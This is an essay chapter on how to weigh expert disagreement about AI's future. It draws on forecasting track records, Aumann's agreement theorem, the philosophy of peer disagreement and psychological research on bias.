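Whatever happens, the two confident experts average 0.4525, nearly twice as bad as the score of the person who said 50 percent. Each expected to do far better. Someone who states 95 percent confidence and is right 95 percent of the time averages about 0.05.

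When two people give opposite probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* for an event, their average Brier score is 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)², whether or not the event happens. If they say 60 and 40 percent, their average is only 0.01 worse than if both had said 50 percent. If they say 95 and 5 percent, it is 0.20 worse. Disagreement therefore does little harm to the average score unless the forecasters are also very confident.

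One of the confident experts will look brilliant afterwards, but a single event can't show whether that was insight or luck. Over many events, someone who always says 95 percent has to be right more than 72.5 percent of the time to get a better Brier score than someone who always says 50. If two experts take opposite sides every time, at most one of them can do this. You can expect the best score by reporting your real credence. If that is 70 percent, your expected score is 0.21 if you say so, about 0.27 if you say 95, and 0.25 if you say 50, where lower is better.

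### Tetlock's political experts

The largest test of expert forecasts comes from politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities and waiting to see what happened. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 experts made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and they included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. He asked them whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. They made 82,361 predictions in total, according to an account that the blogger ayjay (2010) quotes.

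A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. One example, from Collins's notes on the book (also titled *Expert Political Judgment*), is whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or somewhere between. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that he asked about subjects both inside and outside each person's field. This let him check whether specialists did better in their own fields.

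The records of the experts Tetlock studied mostly did not support their confidence. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowledge of a subject increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. A rule that assumed recent trends would continue beat them, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that about 15 percent of the events the experts had called impossible happened, and about 25 percent of those they had called certain did not. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was how overconfident the experts were.

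Some experts forecast better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many smaller things, distrust grand theories, remember their mistakes and can see why the opposite of what they predict might happen. Foxes were better at calibration and at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't.

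Both sides of the AI dispute include people who argue like hedgehogs, applying one idea to every question about the future. For one person the idea is that intelligence produces more intelligence, and for another it is that new technology always spreads slowly. Tetlock's result is a reason to trust both of them less than they trust themselves. But it is an average over thousands of questions about many countries. A hedgehog whose one idea is right about AI would forecast AI better than the foxes, and the study doesn't show how to identify that person in advance.

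### When experience makes people better judges

Years of experience help firefighters more than years of studying politics helped Tetlock's experts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition fails, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They report that they expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most.

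Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that some signs predict what comes next, and people need plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how.

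When these conditions are missing, years of work can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Feedback can even mislead them. An early twentieth-century doctor felt sure he could tell which patients would soon develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He was often right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

Long-range forecasts of technology fail both tests. No one has seen AGI arrive, so no one can have learned which signs come before it. Someone who forecasts thirty years ahead sees perhaps one or two results in a career, too late to learn much from them.

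AI researchers do get quick feedback on some of their other predictions. Someone who trains models may predict that a change will improve the results, find out within days, and become very good at such predictions after hundreds of attempts. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of real skill at some tasks and none at others "fractionated expertise", and think it is normal. Kahneman thinks it explains part of professionals' overconfidence, because they apply the confidence they gained on short-term problems to long-term ones. An economist who forecasts next year's growth well could, for example, be too confident in a forecast of growth in 2050.

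Feeling certain doesn't help people notice the mistake. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends much more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Weak but consistent evidence can therefore make someone very sure. This may help explain why people with one big theory of AI sound so certain. They interpret each new event through the theory, so each event seems to confirm it.

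The argument has limits. Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, whereas many AI forecasts use explicit models and data. Their most pessimistic example was long-term political forecasting, which they regarded as impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Technology depends less on single people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report of an early survey of AI researchers, points out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. A forecaster can extend such a trend without any intuition. Predicting what people will do with cheaper computing is harder, and more like predicting politics.

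### How old forecasts of technology turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright assembled a panel to check the list and published the results in 2002 in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, a poor result for events described as very likely. In computers and communications, however, about 80 percent of the forecasts were correct. Albright attributed this to long, steady trends in cost and performance, which supports the view that technology is easier to forecast where a reliable trend exists.

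Forecasts about AI itself are more recent, and they went wrong in a different way. An analyst at Open Philanthropy scored predictions from a tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic effects. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the work. If the analysis is right, these errors are roughly what someone who believes that AI spreads slowly would have predicted.

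Feedback seems to help. From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected yearly forecasts of benchmark scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes how they turned out. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the actual score was at the upper extreme of what they had thought possible. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus community's were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

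### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about explosive growth also asked short-range questions. This was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, people who study AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

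Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
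| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result 2.3 percent has a Brier score of about 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. One who gave it 8.6 percent does only a little better, at 0.84. But the four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that pushed up all four results.

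Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

On all these questions the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood their subject better than the climate experts understood theirs. Or perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and the AI experts happened to have picked one that moved fast. Six results are too few to distinguish these explanations, but if the second is right, the AI experts' better forecasts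 were partly due to luck.

The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So knowledge and forecasting skill both seem to improve accuracy.

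Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This makes both the forecasters' failure to beat the rules and their correct answers weaker evidence about their skill. For example, someone who correctly predicted that no country would use a nuclear weapon may have had no more insight than someone who assumed that nothing would change.

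The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

### Whether the better forecasters worry more

Both sides of the AI dispute appeal to track records. Skeptics can say that superforecasters have the best record of anyone and think catastrophe is very unlikely. People who fear a catastrophe can answer that superforecasters badly misjudged AI, while AI experts, who tend to worry more, came closer.

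The Forecasting Research Institute tested such claims by dividing the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and comparing the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on the long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

Earlier, in 2023, when almost none of the questions had answers yet, the institute measured how well participants could predict one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risks, which seemed to favor the skeptics. But predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events, and the pattern did not show up once the institute could measure accuracy against real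 events.

This weakens both appeals to authority. A superforecaster's record is a good reason to trust her on next year's election, but this data gives no special reason to trust her on extinction. Nor does it give a special reason to trust an AI researcher on extinction because he foresaw the rise in test scores. Both have to rely on arguments, which other people can judge without knowing who made them.

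The finding doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. Thirty-eight questions are a noisy test, and luck would hide a modest correlation. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a participant could score well overall and still misjudge AI badly. A separate score for the AI questions would be more relevant but even noisier.

Even an excellent record of predicting AI benchmark scores would not settle the main dispute about catastrophe. The superforecasters who estimated Carlsmith's six steps disagreed with him mostly about what would happen after people built dangerous AI, and benchmark scores are very little help in predicting that. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent, but this question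 is also about what AI can do.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is also a slow way to learn who was right. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent a year and a concerned expert puts it at 1 percent. The skeptic then gives ten safe years a probability of about 99 percent, and the concerned expert gives them about 90 percent. If the ten years pass safely, the likelihood ratio in the skeptic's favor is only 1.1. An observer who began undecided between the two should now favor the skeptic by about 52 to 48, even though the skeptic will have been right every year.

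## Whether it is rational to stay confident when equals disagree

When neither past forecasts nor the next ten years will show which expert is right, each can still treat the disagreement of a capable, well-informed person as evidence. Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer if they are as well informed as you are and as good at judging the question. The more an expert respects her opponent, the harder it is to explain why she stays sure. A theorem from 1976 implies that, under certain conditions, she cannot rationally stay sure while her opponent still disagrees.

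### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their credences in a claim after receiving new information are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have learned completely different things and neither tells the other what they learned.

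One of Aumann's examples, with a story added, shows why common knowledge matters. Maya and Ben are studying a new battery. They agree that four possibilities are equally likely, and that the battery works in two of them. Each then runs a test and knows what the other's test can detect. Maya's test shows whether the truth is among the first two possibilities or the last two. Ben's test shows only whether the truth is the fourth possibility.

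| Possibility | Does the battery work? | Maya can't distinguish it from | Ben can't distinguish it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | Yes | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | No | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | None |

Maya is left with possibilities 1 and 2, so her credence that the battery works is 1/2. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, so his is 1/3. Each knows the other's credence. Maya has ruled out 4, so she knows that Ben has three possibilities left. Ben knows that Maya has two left and that the battery works in exactly one of them, whichever two they are. But Ben can't rule out 3. If 3 were true, Maya couldn't rule out 4, and if 4 were true, Ben would be certain that the battery works. So Ben doesn't know that Maya knows his credence, and their credences aren't common knowledge.

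Now suppose they talk, and Ben says that his credence is 1/3. Maya already knew that, but his statement publicly rules out 4, so if 3 were true she would now be certain that the battery fails. She says that her credence is still 1/2. Ben can therefore rule out 3 as well, and his own credence rises to 1/2, even though Maya has only repeated her number and given him no reasons for it.

The proof works by averaging over the smallest set of possibilities that Maya and Ben commonly know to contain the truth. This set is made up of whole groups of possibilities, where Maya can tell the groups apart but not the possibilities within a group. If her credence in the claim is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *q*₁, in every group, so *q*₁ is also the probability of the claim across the whole set. By the same reasoning, that probability is Ben's credence, *q*₂. Since they share a prior, the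 claim has only one probability across the set, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Before Maya and Ben talked, the set contained all four possibilities, and the battery worked in half of them. Maya's credence would have been 1/2 in either of her groups. Ben's would have been 1/3 in one of his groups and 1 in the other, so his credence wasn't common knowledge and the theorem didn't yet apply.

### Whether real experts meet the conditions

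The theorem assumes common knowledge, honesty, unlimited reasoning ability and a common prior. Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed later results in *Are Disagreements Honest?* and found that the first three assumptions matter less than they seem to.

Experts who argue in public come close to having common knowledge of their disagreement. If both are almost certain of each other's opinions, the theorem still allows only a small difference. It also applies when their only common knowledge is that one estimate is at least as high as the other.

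A stated credence may not show how much evidence is behind it, though. Aumann imagines two people tossing a coin of unknown bias, each in private. One gets three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. The other gets one head in four and puts it at 1/3. Each could have reached the same number after a single toss, so neither can tell how much evidence the other has. If both made four tosses, their pooled evidence gives 1/2, but if the second person made only one, it gives 4/7. They can work this out by exchanging revised credences until they agree, or they can say how many tosses they made. According to a calculation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Cowen and Hanson cite, the exchange needn't take long. After about a thousand bits, the equivalent of 125 typed characters, two ideal reasoners have less than a 10 percent chance of differing by more than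 10 percent.

Real experts may also doubt each other's honesty, because people exaggerate in debates. But a small doubt can't explain a large disagreement. An expert who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her opponent is insincere can discount his opinion by only about that much, which is too little to account for the gap between the skeptical group's 0.1 percent and the concerned group's 25 percent.

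Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied people who share a prior and want to follow Bayes' rule but, like everyone, can't do all the calculations. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks and they still knowingly disagree, they must also disagree about the size of someone's average error. Private information about the world doesn't help them estimate that error. So differences in information can't fully explain their dispute, and part of it must be about who reasons better.

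Real experts can predict how they will disagree, which is a sign that they don't meet all the conditions. Hanson (2002) showed in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that two people with a common prior can't publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. Yet anyone who has heard the skeptics' estimate of 0.1 percent can predict that the concerned group's next estimate will be higher.

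### Different priors and the charge of dishonesty

Aumann's theorem fails without a common prior. Two people who start with very different odds can fully know each other's opinions and still disagree, so whether the theorem counts against them depends on whether priors may reasonably differ. The economist John Harsanyi held that people with exactly the same information should have the same credences. Other writers treat a prior more like a taste, which cannot be wrong. Aumann thought his theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he added that they may suspect each other of bias.

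Cowen and Hanson ask which prior beliefs people accept in others. They call a disagreement dishonest if those involved break the standards they apply to everyone else, usually by deceiving themselves. For example, people criticise colleagues who think highly of themselves without evidence. But in one survey 94 percent of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Someone whose prior beliefs include "I reason better than other people" can keep their opinion in almost any argument. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people are not fundamentally seeking the truth.

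Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. If one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics is a consistent truth-seeker who abides by these standards, and each academic has a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of truth-seekers should have found each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair.

The evidence doesn't fully support the charge that people who keep disagreeing are dishonest. Pairs of people who have stopped disagreeing could easily go unnoticed, because they would have little reason to announce it. People can also have different priors without either assuming they are cleverer than the other. For example, their priors may come from different historical comparisons. Two honest people could therefore disagree about AI for a long time.

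Cowen and Hanson have a better argument, based on where priors come from. If you discovered that a memory error had changed one of your beliefs, you would want to correct that belief. Suppose an economist expects slow growth but thinks she would have expected explosive growth if she had studied computer science. If she thinks her choice of degree had nothing to do with which forecast is true, her prior is partly an accident, and she should hold it less firmly. She may reply that economics taught her something relevant, which is often true. In that case she has evidence she can explain to the computer scientists, and they can judge how strong it is.

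### Splitting a restaurant bill

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through simple cases. In the best-known one, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), you and four friends agree to add a 20 percent tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right about equally often. Neither of you is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks you should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

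This is the conciliatory view, which says that you should move toward the opinion of an epistemic peer. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Before doing the sum, you thought that if the two of you disagreed, each would be equally likely to be wrong.
2. You also knew that your own working would seem right to you, so the fact that it does tells you nothing new.
3. You can't argue that your friend must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that is the point in dispute.
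4. You should therefore still think that each of you is equally likely to be wrong, and become less sure of $43.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the third step with an example. Suppose you and a friend seem equally good at judging close horse races, and you both watch a long series of them without ever learning the official results. If you could reasonably be 70 percent sure of being right whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times and your friend about thirty. You would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga thinks is absurd.

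A variation on the restaurant case seems to count against the third step. If your friend says each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, you can reasonably dismiss her answer, apparently by relying on your own reasoning about the bill. Christensen replies that you have also checked that your answer isn't larger than the whole bill. This kind of check hardly ever fails, and your friend probably hasn't made it. So you have a reason to trust your method over hers that doesn't assume your answer is right.

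Feeling very sure is not a good reason to stay confident when an equal disagrees. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend has a ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The ticket's number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add them, get a losing number, and are more than 99.9999 percent sure that she has lost. Then she adds them and says she has won. If she isn't joking and is as good at addition as you are, your confidence should drop a long way.

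Elga considers a dispute in which each person finds the other's answer insane. If each side has been right about equally often in such disputes, neither person should favor their own answer. The argument about AI and growth looks more like this than like the case of the friend who said $450, though an expert who finds a rival's forecast ridiculous may think otherwise. Economists and technologists each find the other side's numbers absurd, and neither side has a record of winning such arguments.

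In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) objects on different grounds. He thinks the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. If your credence is 70 percent, your peer's is slightly lower and both are reasonable, why should either of you change? Christensen answers with a case about two doctors. One is 65 percent sure of a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is just as sure of a diagnosis that calls for a different treatment. The first doctor can't comfortably order the painful treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion equally well.

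The conciliatory view also runs into trouble when philosophers disagree about the view itself. Weatherson points out that able philosophers reject it, so by their own standard its supporters seem to have reason to doubt it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes the general version. He defends a narrower one, under which people should give ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. Christensen told 3:16 AM, an interview site, that he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". The problem matters less for forecasts of technology, which Elga's narrower version can still cover.

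People who accept the view still have to decide how far to move their estimates, and Christensen offers no formula. If a skeptic at 0.1 percent and a concerned person at 25 percent counted each other as peers, averaging their probabilities would put both at about 12.6 percent. Taking the geometric mean of their odds would put both at about 1.8 percent, which is still eighteen times the skeptic's original estimate.

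### Whether better reasoning counts for more

Kelly mainly objects that splitting the difference doesn't account for who read the evidence correctly. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20 percent likely. One says 20 percent and the other says 80. If each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own, both end up at 50 percent, and the person who made no mistake has moved as far as the one who did.

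He starts from the premise that what you should believe depends on all your evidence. After the two people talk, their evidence still includes everything they studied, along with both opinions. If the opinions are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the original evidence should keep the answer below 50 percent, so the person who said 80 should move further than the person who said 20. This is a moderate form of the steadfast view, in which the quality of the actual reasoning matters as well as the reasoners' general ability.

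Kelly adds a case in which two peers both overestimate how likely a claim is. The evidence makes the claim 30 percent likely, but one person says 70 percent and the other says 90. They split the difference at 80 percent. The equal weight view seems to imply that this is a reasonable credence, although neither person has understood the evidence.

He thinks that even people who are right should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. The proof is correct, but each of them says it is unsound. She should become less sure of it, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes and now has evidence that she may have made one here. The opinions of enough peers can outweigh almost any other evidence.

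But it is hard for people to tell whether they are the one who reasoned well, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure. Both sides will therefore think the other should move further. The philosopher Catherine Elgin adds, in her essay *Persistent disagreement* for the magazine Seminar, that if people can easily dismiss a peer's opinion, the disagreement gives them no reason to check their own work. Kelly answers the first objection that good and bad reasoning can feel alike without being equally good. This is true, but it helps an outside judge more than the two people arguing.

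The two views have similar implications for long-range forecasts. Kelly says that other people's opinions count for more when the original evidence is weak, and the evidence about AGI and explosive growth is far weaker than a mathematical proof. So on Kelly's view, too, an expert should take her peers' opinions about AI very seriously, and near-certainty on either side has little support.

### Opponents who disagree about many connected questions

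Both views apply to people who regard each other as peers, and opponents in a long public dispute often don't see each other that way. In Elga's example, two friends at opposite ends of politics disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, how important rights are in ethics, and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, each friend thinks the other has been wrong about most of the related questions, and so expects the other to be wrong about abortion too. Neither counts the other as a peer on abortion, so the conciliatory view doesn't require either to move halfway.

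You could ask the two friends to set aside all the related questions as well. Elga thinks this would leave them too little to form any definite opinion of each other's judgement.

Disputes about AI are tangled in the same way. After the two sides agreed on their terms, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* still disagreed about several questions that bear on when strong AGI will arrive. Judging by its own views, each side has therefore found the other wrong about all of them. Both can listen politely and carefully, accept the conciliatory view in principle, and still see no reason to change their minds.

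This describes well how people stay certain but does little to justify their certainty. Each side judges the other's reliability by its own answers, which nobody has checked, a method Elga rejected for the horse races. He could reply that the two race judges began as peers, whereas the political opponents never did. That difference explains why the conciliatory view doesn't require the political opponents to change their views, but it gives neither of them any evidence of being the better judge. Each has the same grounds for considering the other less reliable, and at most one of them can be right.

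Disagreements on connected questions also provide less evidence about an opponent's judgment than the same number of independent disagreements. Four of the seven points on which Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy clashed depended on one question, whether AI will advance gradually. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her answer to a root question like that, and nine of her other answers follow from it. That reasoning gives her only 80 percent confidence in the other nine. If she decides that her opponent is hopeless because he has made ten separate mistakes, she is counting one possible mistake ten times.

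An expert has a better reason to treat an opponent as less reliable if the opponent got related questions wrong whose answers are now known. She could also point to a method that both sides trust but only she has used, such as checking that one person's share of a bill doesn't exceed the total. Without such evidence, she may not have to split the difference, but she should remember that an equally careful opponent could discount her judgment in the same way.

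### Judging outside one's own field

An expert who is a peer on one part of a question may be a beginner on another. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines experts who make confident judgements in fields where they lack the evidence or the skills. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested this and found no benefit, Pauling accused them of careless science.

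Trespassers find it hard to notice their mistakes because they lack the training to recognize them. They may also assume that skills from their own field will work equally well in the new one. Pauling knew a great deal about the chemistry of vitamin C, but he needed a clinical trial to find out how it affects patients.

Ballantyne pays particular attention to questions that no single field can answer, and forecasts about technology are nearly always of this kind. In Joseph Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe, the first is mainly about computer science, and the second, about incentives to build such systems, is partly about economics. Whether an AI could disempower humanity depends on military and computer security, among other things, and the last step is largely about ethics. Nobody is an expert in all of these fields, so anyone who gives a single probability for the whole argument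 is making some judgments outside their expertise.

Ballantyne recommends more modesty and more cooperation between fields. One way to cooperate is to defer on each part of a question to the people who know most about it. For example, if an AI researcher and an economist want to know whether economic growth will pass 10 percent after AI learns to do most research, each could defer to the other on the parts the other knows better.

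| | AI researcher | Economist | Each defers on the other's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most research by 2035 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| If so, growth passes 10 percent | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Both happen | 48% | 4% | 12% |

The combined answer is far from both original answers, even though each expert kept their own number on the subject they know best. If they had argued only about 48 and 4 percent, they might have missed that each was relying on a guess about the other's field.

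Deferring like this doesn't always work. People who choose to study a technology may expect too much of it, so the AI researcher's 60 percent could be too high. It isn't clear that any field has real expertise on some steps, such as how people would respond to a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Outsiders sometimes find mistakes that a whole profession has overlooked. They are most convincing when they know the profession's best evidence and can explain what is wrong with it.

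### How a layperson can choose between experts

Deferring requires knowing which experts to trust, and outside their own field experts face the same problem as everyone else. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered it in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how someone who can't judge a technical question directly could choose between two experts who disagree about it, and suggested five kinds of evidence:

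- the arguments each expert gives, including their answers to the other's objections;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, as shown by degrees, prizes and appointments;
- whether either has interests or biases that might affect their judgement;
- how often each has been right in the past.

A layperson can learn something from an argument without following all of it. In the dispute over nanotechnology, for example, a reader who knows no chemistry can see that neither Eric Drexler nor Richard Smalley answered the other's main question. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is good at debating.

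The number of experts who share a view matters only if they reached it at least partly independently. If each expert is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and you start with no opinion, one expert's answer should make you 70 percent confident in it. If a second and a third independently agree, your confidence should rise to about 84 and then 93 percent. But if the others would have repeated whatever the first one said, your confidence should stay at 70 percent, even if there were a thousand of them. For this reason, growth forecasts that borrow from Daron Acemoglu's should count for less than independent ones.

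Prizes don't help much in deciding which experts to trust about AI risk. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the danger of an AI catastrophe far more seriously than he does. It is also hard to judge the experts by their interests, since people on both sides have money, jobs or reputations at stake.

Goldman thought that experts' past records might be the best of the five tests. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. People can check forecasts of AI's test scores in a similar way, but not forecasts of extinction. A layperson who finds that the five tests favor neither expert has no reason to be as certain as either, and can reasonably settle on a credence between theirs.

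## Explaining opponents by their motives

One of Goldman's tests is whether an expert has interests that might affect their judgement. People in the AI dispute often use it, mostly on their opponents. Some say companies warn about AI to sell it, and others say skeptics are protecting their investments or careers. Such charges are sometimes true, but people also make them when their only evidence of bias is that someone disagrees with them.

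### Naive realism

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described this habit in 1996 under the name naive realism. In their account, as summarised in doc.surf's *Naive realism*, people believe they see the world objectively, so they expect any sensible person with the same information to agree. When someone doesn't, they assume that person must be ignorant, irrational or biased.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross described how this happens in conflicts. People think their opponents would agree if they listened. If the opponents listen and still disagree, people blame bias. Someone who worries about AI may similarly assume at first that a skeptic hasn't read the arguments. If the skeptic turns out to know them well, as Thorstad does, it is tempting to look for something clouding his judgement.

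The skeptic may be biased, but the disagreement alone doesn't show that he is, because he could equally cite it to show that the worried person is biased.

### The bias blind spot

People are worse at noticing bias in themselves than in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

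Students at a leading university might be right to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85. These students did not claim to be any better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings at the time or soon afterwards, but may never notice that they weighed an argument unfairly.

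In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and said how the most accurate measure available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Unless the group was unusually virtuous, only about 45 of the 91 could have been better than the typical student, so at least 34 of the 79 should have expected a lower rating.

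In the third study, pairs of strangers took a "social intelligence" test. The researchers then gave one person in each pair a high score and the other a low score, at random. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test was more valid. People in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a scale of 1 to 7) more than their own score had influenced their own (3.57). Most of this difference came from the people with high scores, who suspected their partners of making excuses.

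These samples were small and mostly students, but *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports that later studies have often found the same blind spot, even in children. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives naive realism as one cause. Another is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, although bias usually works unconsciously. An AI executive who examines her own thoughts and finds no financial motive has therefore learned little about whether money affects her judgement, and the same is true of a skeptic whose profession AI might replace.

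### How far apart people think they are

People also tend to think that opposing groups disagree more than they do. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked students about the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a car in 1986 as he fled a group of white men in New York's Howard Beach neighborhood. The 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 people in the political middle read the same account, rated how true they thought various statements about the case were, and guessed how the liberals and conservatives would answer. In the table, 100 is the harshest possible view of the pursuers and 0 the harshest possible view of Griffith.

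| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Liberals' guesses | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Conservatives' guesses | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Neutral students' guesses | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

All three groups thought the gap was at least four times its real size. Conservatives were badly wrong about other conservatives, and the neutral students exaggerated most, so dislike of the other side can't be the whole explanation.

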